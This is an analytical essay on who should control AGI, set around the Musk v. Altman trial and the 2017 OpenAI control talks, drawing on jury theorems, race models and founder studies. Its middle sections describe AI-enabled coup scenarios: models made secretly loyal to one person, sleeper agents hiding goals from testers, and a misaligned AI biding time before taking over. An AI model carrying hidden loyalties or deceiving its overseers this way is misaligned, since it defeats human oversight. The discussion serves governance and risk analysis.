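Altman testified that Musk refused to sign such a contract. If true, this is better evidence than anything in "Honest Thoughts". But Altman was a defendant. A founder who had no intention of controlling AGI might also refuse, perhaps because he disliked the proposed date or feared that the others would push him out before the work was done.

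Musk's reaction to the email is ambiguous. He ended the talks when he could have answered the charge by offering a fixed end to his control. But someone bent on owning AGI would have had good reason to keep bargaining with Sutskever and Brockman, who had just said they would do almost anything to work with him. Musk's later conduct supports their suspicion more clearly, since nobody can remove him from SpaceX without his own votes. They seem to have judged his preferences well, although wanting to keep control is different from intending to abuse it.

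Sutskever and Brockman also wrote that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator "if you chose to". That objection applies even to someone who never would, so it did not depend on their being right about Musk. He had reasoned in much the same way about Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Sutskever and Brockman reminded him of his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship and said they shared it.

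### Power without other people's cooperation

Musk had said that his co-founders' greatest power was their ability to leave. Powerful people have always had to worry about this. Rulers need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their orders and workers to pay taxes, and any of these people can refuse, stall, leak or quit. Executives depend on their staff in the same way.

Rose Hadshar, who studies the effects of advanced AI at Forethought, notes in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Anyone who leads that many people has to convince most of them that the work is good, or at least acceptable.

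AGI could do much of that work instead. If researchers refuse to train a dangerous model today, their chief executive has to persuade them, replace them or give up. If AI systems can do the research, he can let the researchers go, along with the engineers who would have noticed a strange change to the code and the lawyers who would have warned the board. Under ordinary founder control, the founder still depends on employees. Zuckerberg, for example, can outvote every other shareholder at Meta, but he needs tens of thousands of people to run the company.

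OpenAI's founders also expected to become less open with outsiders as they got closer to AGI. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that this would make sense, and Musk replied "Yup". Under that plan, outsiders would have had less access to OpenAI's technology just as control of it became more valuable.

Developers will probably not automate all of this work at once. As long as a company needs even a few dozen people to run its data centres and check its models, those people can stop the work, and each of them is harder to replace than one researcher among a thousand. But a founder can pick a few dozen people for their loyalty, pay them huge sums and watch them closely, which he cannot do with thousands.

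Employees who resign can also alert a regulator or a newspaper, even if the company carries on without them. Colleagues have the most leverage early on, and should use it then to get written limits on a founder's power.

### How a small group could seize a country

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how someone might use control of AI to take control of a state. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and breaking into computers. They think that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy. They name three risk factors.

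AI systems could be loyal to one person. A general who plans a coup has to allow for the chance that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd, but drones and robots trained to obey a single commander would not refuse. Militaries will presumably be careful with such weapons, but competition with other countries could rush them. After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little if machines did the strikers' jobs, and the new ruler could replace even his own supporters with machines.

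AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person, advancing his interests while appearing to serve the public or the law. A chief executive who has replaced his staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. A government might eventually deploy later models in its army without knowing whom they served.

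Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it. This is good evidence that hidden goals are possible, but much weaker evidence that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of models and get past a military's own testers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a hidden loyalty might do both if the developer's technology were far ahead of the testers'.

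A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs already limit frontier development to a few organisations, and executives can restrict access further, citing security or productivity. A small group with millions of copies of a very capable model could design weapons without human engineers who might expose them, or break into military systems the state has already deployed. A few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

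Secret loyalties and exclusive access matter most for a company like the one Musk proposed, because a founder could start using either without an army's cooperation and might not need to own shares. The three researchers illustrate their argument with a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves, whom the American government appoints to run a central AI project in 2030. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has all future systems made secretly loyal to himself, and he eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

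The story is useful to a drafter because Reeves gets sole control through his daily command of the technology, though as fiction it is not evidence that any of this will happen. A chief executive could have taken control from even Musk's 16-member board in this way if its members could not check what he told the company's models to do.

A person who controls a company is still far from controlling a country. Hadshar herself notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and that someone who seized one institution might still be far from making every important decision about the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that concentrated power alone does not establish a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one should explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

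Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar meet that test fairly well for employees and soldiers, because AI could replace both. They have less evidence about courts, legislatures and rival companies, which would have to miss the preparations or react too late for a coup to succeed. Their argument supports treating sole control of AGI as a serious risk, but it does not show that sole control would probably end in a coup.

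### Objections to the coup argument

Readers of the researchers' summary on LessWrong, a discussion forum, asked whether a takeover by a person might be worth having if it prevented a takeover by AI. If a human takeover would destroy 10% of the value of the future and an AI takeover would destroy all of it, the human takeover would be the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. This assumes that the human takeover would completely remove the risk of an AI takeover.

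Another participant replied that the risks of a coup and an AI takeover are linked. Someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI with a lot of power, and he can't easily use people to supervise it because most people oppose him. If he still ends up in charge, the AI was probably obedient, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. For instance, the chance of an AI takeover might be 20% overall but only 5% in the cases where AI would have obeyed a coup leader. In those cases, the coup would lose 10% of the future to avoid an expected loss of 5%.

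The debate then turned to whether an AI's obedience would show that it could be trusted. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from its makers', might keep a useful human ruler in place while it gathered power. His success would then be poor evidence that anyone could trust the AI. This possibility weakens the reply, but it does not support sole control, because people would have handed power to one man and still faced an AI takeover.

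Another worry raised on the forum is that leaders who take the danger seriously may respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI developers, or by trying to take control first. One participant agreed that people who fear the other side will seize power start to want more power themselves. This resembles what happened at OpenAI in 2017. Musk had helped to found it because he feared DeepMind, and within two years he was asking for control of it. The participant argued that only one person or a small, tight group can win such a contest, and you are very unlikely to be the winner, so you do better to join with everyone else and prevent it.

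### Stuart Russell on the first developer's advantage

Sole control is more dangerous if one developer gets far ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified at the 2026 trial that "whichever company develops AGI first would have a very big advantage" and that he expected its lead over everyone else to keep growing.

The usual explanation is that AI would speed up the research that improves AI. If two developers are six months apart and both advance at a steady pace, the follower is always six months of ordinary progress behind. If progress keeps accelerating, the follower may still be six months behind, but the gap in ability widens because the leader does more in each half-year than in the last. The gap could widen further if the leader keeps its best systems to itself and the follower has to use older ones.

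Musk's lawyers called Russell as an expert witness and paid him $5,000 an hour. The fee is no reason to think he misstated his views, but his role was limited. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* explains that he described the general pressures around AGI and was not there to examine OpenAI's corporate documents in detail or assess its internal safety policies. His testimony supports the view that the first AGI developer could be unusually powerful, but it offers little evidence about who should run that developer.

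This point was also awkward for Musk. If the first developer gains a large and growing lead, both the control he asked for in 2017 and his control of xAI look more dangerous. Judge Gonzalez Rogers remarked, while the jury was out of the room, that Musk was building a company in the field whose risks he was warning about.

One developer may never gain a large lead over the others. Hadshar lists several ways power could stay spread out: AI may stop improving in the abilities that matter most, automating research may speed it up only modestly, or rivals may catch up quickly. If AGI comes gradually and to several developers, other companies and governments will have their own systems to check how one founder uses his. His control would then resemble Zuckerberg's at Meta today, though over a much more powerful business.

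However, having several AGI developers would not guarantee that control is widely shared. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. If each oligarch had sole control of a company, competition between them would prevent a dictatorship but leave nearly everyone else without a say.

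Nobody negotiating in 2017 could know whether one developer would pull ahead. Sutskever and Brockman still had good reason to plan for that possibility, because limits on a founder do little harm if AGI arrives gradually and may be impossible to add later if it arrives suddenly.

### Law and the state

A company's founder answers to a state with courts, police and an army. Even with a majority on OpenAI's board, Musk would still have had to obey injunctions and pay tax. Governments could also regulate a dangerous model, break up the company or take over the project, as Brockman half expected.

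Governments have so far had selfish as well as legal reasons to look after their citizens. Healthy, contented people work more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, officials might listen more to the companies than to voters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their people's labour.

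The comparison is helpful, but the paper overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia, whose government has spent heavily on its citizens while giving them very little say in how it rules. That makes Saudi Arabia a better warning, because people in an AI economy could also be comfortable and still have lost their power over the state.

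*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the leading company might also use temporary influence to shape national and international rules in its favour, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. None of this would happen as soon as a company built AGI. The law would probably restrain a founder quite well at first, but less well some years later, once the state had come to depend on him.

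Hadshar warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. A president who commanded a loyal automated army would be at least as dangerous as a chief executive who had secretly built one. Laws are most useful if they give courts, legislators and outside auditors some power over a developer, rather than transfer the developer's sole control to a government office.

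### A trustworthy founder and the question of heirs

Some people would rather trust a well-meaning founder than a board that investors have captured. Sutskever and Brockman's email somewhat supports this view. They admitted not pressing Musk about control while they thought their own equity was good enough, and a board full of shareholders could easily do the same.

A good ruler might also do more good than a divided group. Hadshar allows that the person in charge could be unusually competent, might take power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI, and might spread the resulting wealth widely. Someone whose position was completely secure would also have less reason to censor critics or torture dissidents, since rulers often do these things to stay in power.

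The other founders must choose before knowing how a person will behave with that much power. People who are willing to seize control may well have other bad traits, and people who begin with good intentions have little reason to keep serving everyone else once nobody can remove them. The Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. A kind ruler could also do lasting harm through sincere moral mistakes. Hadshar asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A captured board is bad too, but its members can quarrel, and investors, courts or voters may still be able to replace them.

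Even if a founder can be trusted with control, it may pass to someone else when the founder dies. Altman told the jury on 12 May 2026 that, during the 2017 talks, his co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died. Altman called it a "particularly hair-raising moment". He recalled Musk saying something to the effect that he hadn't thought about it much, but "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman said he was not comfortable with that.

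Altman gave this account nearly nine years later, as a defendant, and did not claim to remember the exact words. Zilis's memo confirms that the question came up, but not what Musk answered. Even in Altman's version, Musk was thinking aloud. Owners often leave their companies to their children, and he may not have considered what that would mean if the company had built AGI. If he made the remark, it shows that he was asking for control without a settled idea of who would have it after him, not that he planned a dynasty.

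The people who trusted Musk in 2017 would have had no reason to trust an heir they had never worked with. A structure that relies on one person's character therefore has to end with that person or let others choose the successor.

A dictator's death has often given people a chance to change the regime. Hadshar points out that a government run by AI might preserve a dead dictator's values permanently. The same problem could arise inside a company. A charter can cancel a founder's extra votes when he dies, but the models he trained to follow his wishes will keep following them unless someone has the authority and the technical means to change them. Succession terms therefore have to cover the models' instructions as well as the shares.

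### Altman, Hassabis and anyone else

None of these dangers is unique to Musk. Sutskever and Brockman expressed doubts about Altman in the same email, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treated those doubts as the main news when the messages became public. Musk and Altman have both said that no one person should control AGI, and at the trial each side accused the other of seeking that control. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute as whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. When Musk's lawyer began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so."

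This is a fair answer to anyone who cites "Honest Thoughts" as a reason to prefer Altman. But it does not justify sole control, because an argument that counts equally against Musk, Altman and Hassabis is a reason to give control to none of them. Musk and Altman were also in different positions in 2017. Altman wanted to be chief executive, but nobody had proposed also giving him most of the shares and a majority of the board.

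Sutskever and Brockman were least convincing when they claimed that the founders could create some other structure, because they did not describe one. They came closest when they said that the nonprofit had succeeded because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk, a role they thought they were much worse at. An arrangement that depends on one colleague's willingness to oppose Musk is fragile, since that colleague may leave, change his mind or want control himself. Sutskever and Brockman had also offered to make themselves easy to dismiss, which would have left Altman even more isolated.

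Another structure might have protected OpenAI but not the world. If OpenAI had lost Musk's money and reputation as a result and then fallen behind for good, Google might have built AGI first, and Hassabis might have ended up with the power that all four founders feared. Musk could reasonably have argued that some risk of his becoming a dictator was acceptable if it made a dictatorship at DeepMind much less likely. That argument would have been more persuasive if he had also agreed to firm limits on his own power.

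Sutskever and Brockman objected to a structure in which Musk could keep control if he chose to. Their reasoning does not rule out giving one person control temporarily. They would have had much less to fear if Musk's majority had ended on a date he could not postpone, under rules he could not change, and if control of the models and computers had passed to others at the same time.

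## Whether a group would decide better than one person

Altman told the jury in May 2026 that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI. CTV News quotes his reason: "No matter how good their intents are, this needs a rigorous governance structure." This objection applies even to a founder who would not seize power, because someone who means well can still release a model too early or believe a safety test he should have doubted. Sharing control helps only if the group makes fewer such mistakes than he would, and groups sometimes make more.

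### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for trusting a group. Suppose people vote between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, all are equally reliable and their errors are independent, a majority is right more often than any one voter. As more voters are added, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty.

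Musk first proposed a board of seven directors. If each director is right 60% of the time about whether a model is safe to release, the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven of them are right are about 29%, 26%, 13% and 3%, so a majority is right about 71% of the time. With 15 such directors, the figure would be about 79%. A founder who is also right 60% of the time would reduce his mistakes by more than a quarter, from 40% of decisions to about 29%, by accepting the seven directors' vote.

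The same arithmetic makes a majority less reliable than a single member when each member is usually wrong. If each of the seven is right 40% of the time, a majority is right only about 29% of the time.

A founder may also be a much better judge than his colleagues. If he is right 80% of the time and six others are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of the seven is right about 77% of the time, slightly less often than he is alone. The vote and the founder would do equally well if he were right about 75% of the time. This is a serious argument for leaving an exceptional founder in charge, but someone has to establish that he is exceptional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that any stand-in for competence may mislead. For example, Musk had a superb record in rockets and electric cars by 2017, but it may not have shown how well he would decide when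 to release AGI, which nobody had done before.

### Shared evidence, deference and groupthink

Condorcet's assumption of independence is the hardest to satisfy. A secret ballot stops directors from copying each other's votes, but they can still all be wrong for the same reason. The directors of an AI company will probably read the same safety report, written by people who work for the chief executive.

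Suppose the report is sound two-thirds of the time, and each director has an 80% chance of judging correctly when it is sound and a 20% chance when it is misleading. Each director is then right 60% of the time overall. A majority of seven is right about 66% of the time, compared with 71% if the directors' errors were independent. A second report from outside evaluators would help more than ten more directors, because even a board of a thousand could not do better than 67% with the one report.

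Deference to a founder does more damage. If a founder and six colleagues are each right 60% of the time when they think for themselves, but each colleague copies the founder half the time, a majority is right about 62% of the time, which removes most of the benefit of having a board. If Musk had appointed four of seven directors and all four had voted as he did, the board would have been right exactly as often as Musk.

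Directors might have deferred to Musk even if they owed him nothing. During the 2017 talks, he asked his co-founders to check references with people who had worked closely with him. According to OpenAI, which was fighting him in court when it published this, one of them said that Musk tends to vilify people who quit his companies. If the remark was fair, his colleagues would have had a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

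Groupthink, the habit of suppressing doubts to keep a close group together, can happen without a dominant founder. Brockman and Sutskever, two very clever people, said they had both neglected the question of long-term control during the 2017 talks.

Discussion can help directors who know different things correct one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a group of similar people gains little from talking because they already share the same evidence and habits of mind. Discussion can also hurt, because it makes opinions more alike. A sensible compromise is for each director to write down a view before the founder speaks, and for the board to argue afterwards.

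### Whose values the group brings

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and some of an AI company's decisions may not have one. Whether a model could help someone build a weapon is a factual question, but how much danger is acceptable in return for cheaper medicine is partly a question of values. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the theorem requires only a standard of correctness that exists before the group decides, and that often the problem is that the question is ambiguous. OpenAI's aim of benefiting humanity is ambiguous. One director may take it to mean the people alive today while another includes everyone who will ever live, and counting their votes will not show which of them is right.

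A group's members can also speak for people whom one person would overlook. A founder who thinks mainly about humanity's survival may give little thought to translators who lose their jobs next year. Even if no vote can prove that one set of values is correct, most people would object to living permanently under one person's values.

That advantage largely disappears when one person picks the group. In June 2015, Altman proposed a five-person governing group made up of himself and four technology billionaires. They might have disagreed about engineering and tactics, but they could hardly have represented the world's range of views on wealth, religion or the state. A drafter who wants a board to bring in other values has to let other people appoint some of its members.

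### The case for a single decision-maker

A company racing a well-funded rival can lose by deciding slowly. On a Sunday morning in February 2016, Brockman wrote to Musk that he was not comfortable settling OpenAI's first full-time job offers on his own. He considered one candidate, Ian Goodfellow, one of the two best scientists in the field whom OpenAI did not yet have, and he expected Google to fight to keep him. Musk replied that night and told Brockman to offer more and to revisit existing salaries if necessary, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. A committee that met monthly might have made the same decision only after Goodfellow had signed elsewhere.

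Putting one person in charge also makes it clear whom to blame. If seven directors approve a disastrous release, each can say that the others were persuaded, or that he relied on the expert among them. A founder with the only vote knows when he decides that he will have neither excuse.

A group can also contradict itself, even when every member is consistent. Suppose that two of three directors think a model needs six months of testing, two think it must come out before a rival's, and two expect the rival's in three months. If a different director dissents on each point, each can hold a coherent view, but the board has voted for a plan that nobody can carry out. It will probably give up the testing, because a missed launch is obvious, while a missed danger may go unnoticed. A single founder who cares about safety can set priorities and keep to them when investors complain. He can also promise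 a rival that he will slow down, without having to warn that his board may change its mind.

According to OpenAI, Musk said he wanted full control because he had been burned by not having it. OpenAI does not say which episode he meant, but he may have been thinking of 2000, when the board of the company that became PayPal replaced him as chief executive. A founder could reasonably learn from such an experience to want control. But the directors who replaced him presumably thought he was making mistakes, and the episode does not show that founders are right when they disagree with their boards.

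Some research supports the claim about speed. Minwen Li, Yao Lu and Gordon Phillips found that companies benefit from powerful chief executives in industries where competition is strong and leaders must respond quickly (reported in The Dartmouth's *Tuck study shows firms can benefit from powerful CEOs*, 2018). Frontier AI is such an industry. Jiaqi Zheng, of Oxford's Saïd Business School, found that powerful chief executives perform better under uncertainty without being paid more, and suggested that this is because they can act swiftly and are more willing to share information with the board.

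Neither result supports control that nobody can take away. Zheng notes, among other evidence, that boards dismiss powerful chief executives less often in uncertain times, and argues that boards keep them because they are effective. That argument requires a board that can dismiss them. Li and Phillips both gave Steve Jobs at Apple as an example, but Jobs did not have a majority of Apple's votes, and he left the company in 1985 after its board sided against him.

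The need for speed therefore supports giving a chief executive wide authority over hiring, research and purchases, where mistakes can usually be corrected. It is a much weaker reason to let him decide alone to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward and waiting a week for a vote would rarely lose the race.

### Founder control and company performance

Wasserman (2016), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, studied 6,130 American start-ups. Those whose founders still controlled the board, held the chief executive's job or both were worth significantly less than those whose founders had given up some control. SmartCompany, an Australian business publication, reported the difference as more than 20%.

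This is the largest study directly on the point, but it does not show that founders make bad decisions. Wasserman's explanation is that a start-up depends on outsiders for money and skilled people, and that outsiders ask for control in return. A founder who refuses may therefore end up with a smaller company even if he runs it well. Causation could also run the other way, if the most promising companies attract investors who then insist on board seats. Either way, the finding is relevant to OpenAI in 2017, which needed billions of dollars. Musk was unusual because he was offering to provide much of the money himself.

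Removing a founder also carries risks. Drawing on the same study, strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value* warns that venture capitalists may press a company to take bigger gambles, and that losing a charismatic founder can unsettle investors. This is worrying for an AI developer, since a board of impatient shareholders might well be less careful than the founder it replaced.

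The evidence from large public companies looks more favorable to founder control. Axios' *The founder control premium* (2021) observed that the stock market no longer seemed to discount companies dominated by one person, and cited Tesla as one that traded at a premium. However, famous companies are a poor sample. Few founders still control their companies years after going public, and those who do have usually been very successful, so founders who kept control and ruined the business get little attention.

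Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*, tried to correct for the related problem that performance affects whether a founder keeps the job. They used two factors that affect the chance of having a founder in charge but that profits do not influence: the share of a company's founders who had died and the number of people who had founded it. With this correction, they estimated that having a founder as chief executive improved performance. This is the best evidence in favour of founders, although a founder who is chief executive may not hold a majority of the votes.

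Another result by the same three researchers matters more for AGI. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, Adams and colleagues found that stock returns vary more at companies with powerful chief executives. Their measures of power included whether the chief executive held certain formal titles, had founded the company, or was the only insider on the board. One would expect this result if colleagues tend to talk a leader out of his most extreme ideas, both brilliant and terrible.

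An investor who owns a hundred companies can accept that variation, because one spectacular success covers the losses from many failures. People who live with the first AGI can't spread their risk that way. If one possible mistake is irreversible, it may be reasonable to accept a slightly worse average to avoid the extremes. However, these studies all measure what companies are worth to shareholders, not how often founders make dangerous mistakes, and a reckless release could raise a share price for quite a while.

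### Seven directors and seven developers

The argument for sharing control inside one developer can also be an argument against giving AGI to many developers. Seven directors can restrain each other by voting, but if seven companies can each release a dangerous system, the least cautious company decides for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They assume that everyone wants the common good and makes honest, random errors. If an action is harmful and each of N people wrongly thinks it beneficial with probability p, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With seven developers and a 5% chance of error each, that chance is 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%.

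By Condorcet's theorem, a majority vote gets more reliable as the group grows, because it follows the middle opinion. The curse has the opposite effect when any member can act alone, since the group then follows its most optimistic member, whose opinion gets less reliable as the group grows. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, partly for the hunting. Many people could have done this, and only one of them had to think it harmless for it to happen.

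A veto creates the same problem in reverse, because the most pessimistic person can block a good idea. The figures below assume seven independent people or companies, each with a 5% chance of misjudging a release in either direction.

| Who decides | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release fails to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% |
| Seven directors by majority vote | 0.02% | 0.02% |
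| Seven directors, each with a veto | Almost never | 30% |
| Seven developers, each free to act | 30% | Almost never |

Shared evidence would change these results, because it can lead people to make the same mistakes. If all seven always made the same mistake, every figure in the table would be 5%. Real developers read much of the same research, so their chance of a harmful release is probably below 30%. Commercial pressure raises it again, since a company has less reason to hold back once a rival has released something.

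The table also bears on Musk's proposal that all but one of the directors should approve any new member. If each director wrongly objected to a good candidate 5% of the time, two objections would block that candidate about 4% of the time on a board of seven and 19% of the time on a board of 16. Good candidates would therefore have been harder to approve by the time the board was large enough to share control.

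Naming one person to decide for everyone would lift the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an absurd rule, under which only the tallest person may act, does much better than letting everyone act, a result that a supporter of sole control could fairly cite. In their model, a majority vote does better still, and it does not depend on one person's judgement. They also allow that the voters may be the wrong people. If two of three developers favour a release that will affect millions, and nearly all those millions object, a vote among the three does little to settle whether the release should go ahead.

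The main objection to group decisions is historical. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. That may be true of leaks and scientific theories, which other people can answer or correct, but it is much less reassuring about a system that nobody can switch off.

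### The debate over openness in 2015 and 2016

When OpenAI launched, its founders planned to prevent concentrated power mainly by spreading the technology. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would help a "Dr. Evil", and Altman answered that many AIs would work together to stop the occasional bad actor. Musk said they had debated the question quite a bit. Brockman made the same argument in March 2016, in draft replies to a magazine's fact-checker. He did not claim to have all the answers, and he said OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology.

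Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked the plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published on Slate Star Codex within days of OpenAI's launch. He thought the founders should worry about careless developers instead of a Dr. Evil. He imagined a Dr. Good, who spends years making sure that his AI is safe, and a Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries before the safety work is done, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world decides how soon that happens.

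Alexander's argument depends on AI going from modest to superhuman ability very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and being difficult to control. He agreed that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would usefully stop one owner from gaining too much power. But if the takeoff were hard and control difficult, little time would pass between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled it, so spreading copies would not restrain bad actors.

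On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay. *OpenAI Email Archives* hides the sender's name, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) includes it. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for safety and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. His argument was a good one, although he had an obvious interest in the answer because he ran the laboratory that OpenAI had set out to challenge.

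Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with overwhelming hardware to build an unsafe AI. He proposed that OpenAI share less as AGI came closer, and Musk agreed. Everyone would benefit from the finished technology, but OpenAI would not have to publish the science.

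Sutskever's solution brought back the problem that openness was meant to solve. If OpenAI kept its most powerful systems to itself, someone there would have to decide what to withhold, who could use it and what counted as a benefit to everyone. The founders did not discuss who that would be in January 2016, and twenty months later they fell out over it.

Others defended openness more firmly. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need vast computing resources, and he wanted the public to oppose large secret projects. If he was right about computing, a careless individual could not do much with published code, although a careless company could. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that AI safety researchers were divided. She also thought many people were right to fear concentrated power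 over AGI and its values.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) argues that openness about safety measures and goals looks beneficial on most assumptions, while openness about source code and scientific results could make the race to develop AI closer. This distinction is useful for drafting limits on a founder, because a company can let outsiders inspect its safety tests and tell them who gives its models their instructions without giving anyone the means to copy the models.

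### Races and a founder who leaves

Bostrom had already helped model such races in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between zero and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

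Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Teams keep cutting until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

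With *µ* at 1 and enmity at 0.8, the chance of disaster with two teams is 38%. If a founder leaves and starts a third, it rises to 58%, or to 67% if the quarrel also raises enmity to 1. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. The effect is also much smaller when there are already many teams. With enmity at 0.8, going from six teams to seven raises the chance only from 79% to 82%.

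In the model, adding teams can lower the risk. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, adding a third team lowers the risk from about 5% to 3%. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams and building trust between them would usually help.

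This gives Musk's co-founders a reason to have kept him if they could. OpenAI says they worried in 2017 that he could start a competitor, and Brockman wrote in his journal that he was unsure this would end well. Musk eventually started one. But the same reasoning counts against starting OpenAI at all. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that a credible competitor close behind DeepMind made it more dangerous than it was on its own. The founders had created a rival to DeepMind because they distrusted Hassabis, so they could not easily complain when one of them did the same to OpenAI.

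The model does not support giving a founder sole control to stop him from leaving. It counts every working AI as an equal success, whoever commands it, so it leaves out the danger that Sutskever and Brockman had raised. It also treats each team as a single player, so a merged team has the same effect on the race whether one person or a board runs it. The founder keeps the number of teams down by staying, and the others could have offered Musk money, credit and the chief executive's job to stay without also offering him a majority he could keep.

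## Choosing when control should pass to others

Altman was willing to consider giving Musk temporary control. In an email that came out at the 2026 trial, he wrote that he "desperately" wanted the venture to work with Musk but was worried about control, because he did not think any one person should control the first AGI. According to *A particularly “hair-raising moment” for Altman was a succession plan from Musk*, a short post by The Verge from the trial, he was open to "creative structures" such as Musk having control until a certain milestone. "Creative structures" is the reporter's wording and may not be Altman's. The reporter did not name the milestone or give the email's date, recipients or exhibit number. The email is evidence that Altman would discuss staged control, but not that he had worked out a plan for it.

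Altman, who had seen many founders at Y Combinator, told the jury that they usually refused to give up power when things were going well, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026). *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) quotes Altman's belief that Musk "wanted to have long-term control" and would have had it under the structure Musk proposed. Altman's example was the extra votes Musk wanted at SpaceX before it went public in 2026, which came too late to have shaped Altman's view in 2017.

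Sutskever's testimony is more useful to someone drafting the terms of a handover. He said Musk pushed for control because he felt his other businesses had suffered when he gave some of it up. A founder who believes that can promise in good faith to step back, then keep deciding that the time isn't right. The trigger for the handover therefore has to work whether or not he agrees that the time has come.

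### The memo of 28 August 2017

The most detailed compromise is in the memo Zilis sent Musk after a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. She told him she was passing on what she had heard and was not advocating any of it.

The two men wondered whether Musk needed absolute control or could accept "some sort of creative overrule provision" for cases in which everyone else disagreed with him. "Everyone else" would perhaps mean a broader board, not just the other three founders. In Zilis's summary, the override applied only in extreme situations.

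Requiring all the other directors to oppose Musk would have been a weak check. If he made a bad decision on a board of seven, and each of the other six directors independently had a 90% chance of opposing it, all six would oppose it only 53% of the time. With 15 other directors, the figure falls to 21%. If four of the six were enough, they would stop him 98% of the time. Unanimity also lets any director Musk appointed protect his decision, so a drafter should leave his appointees out of the count.

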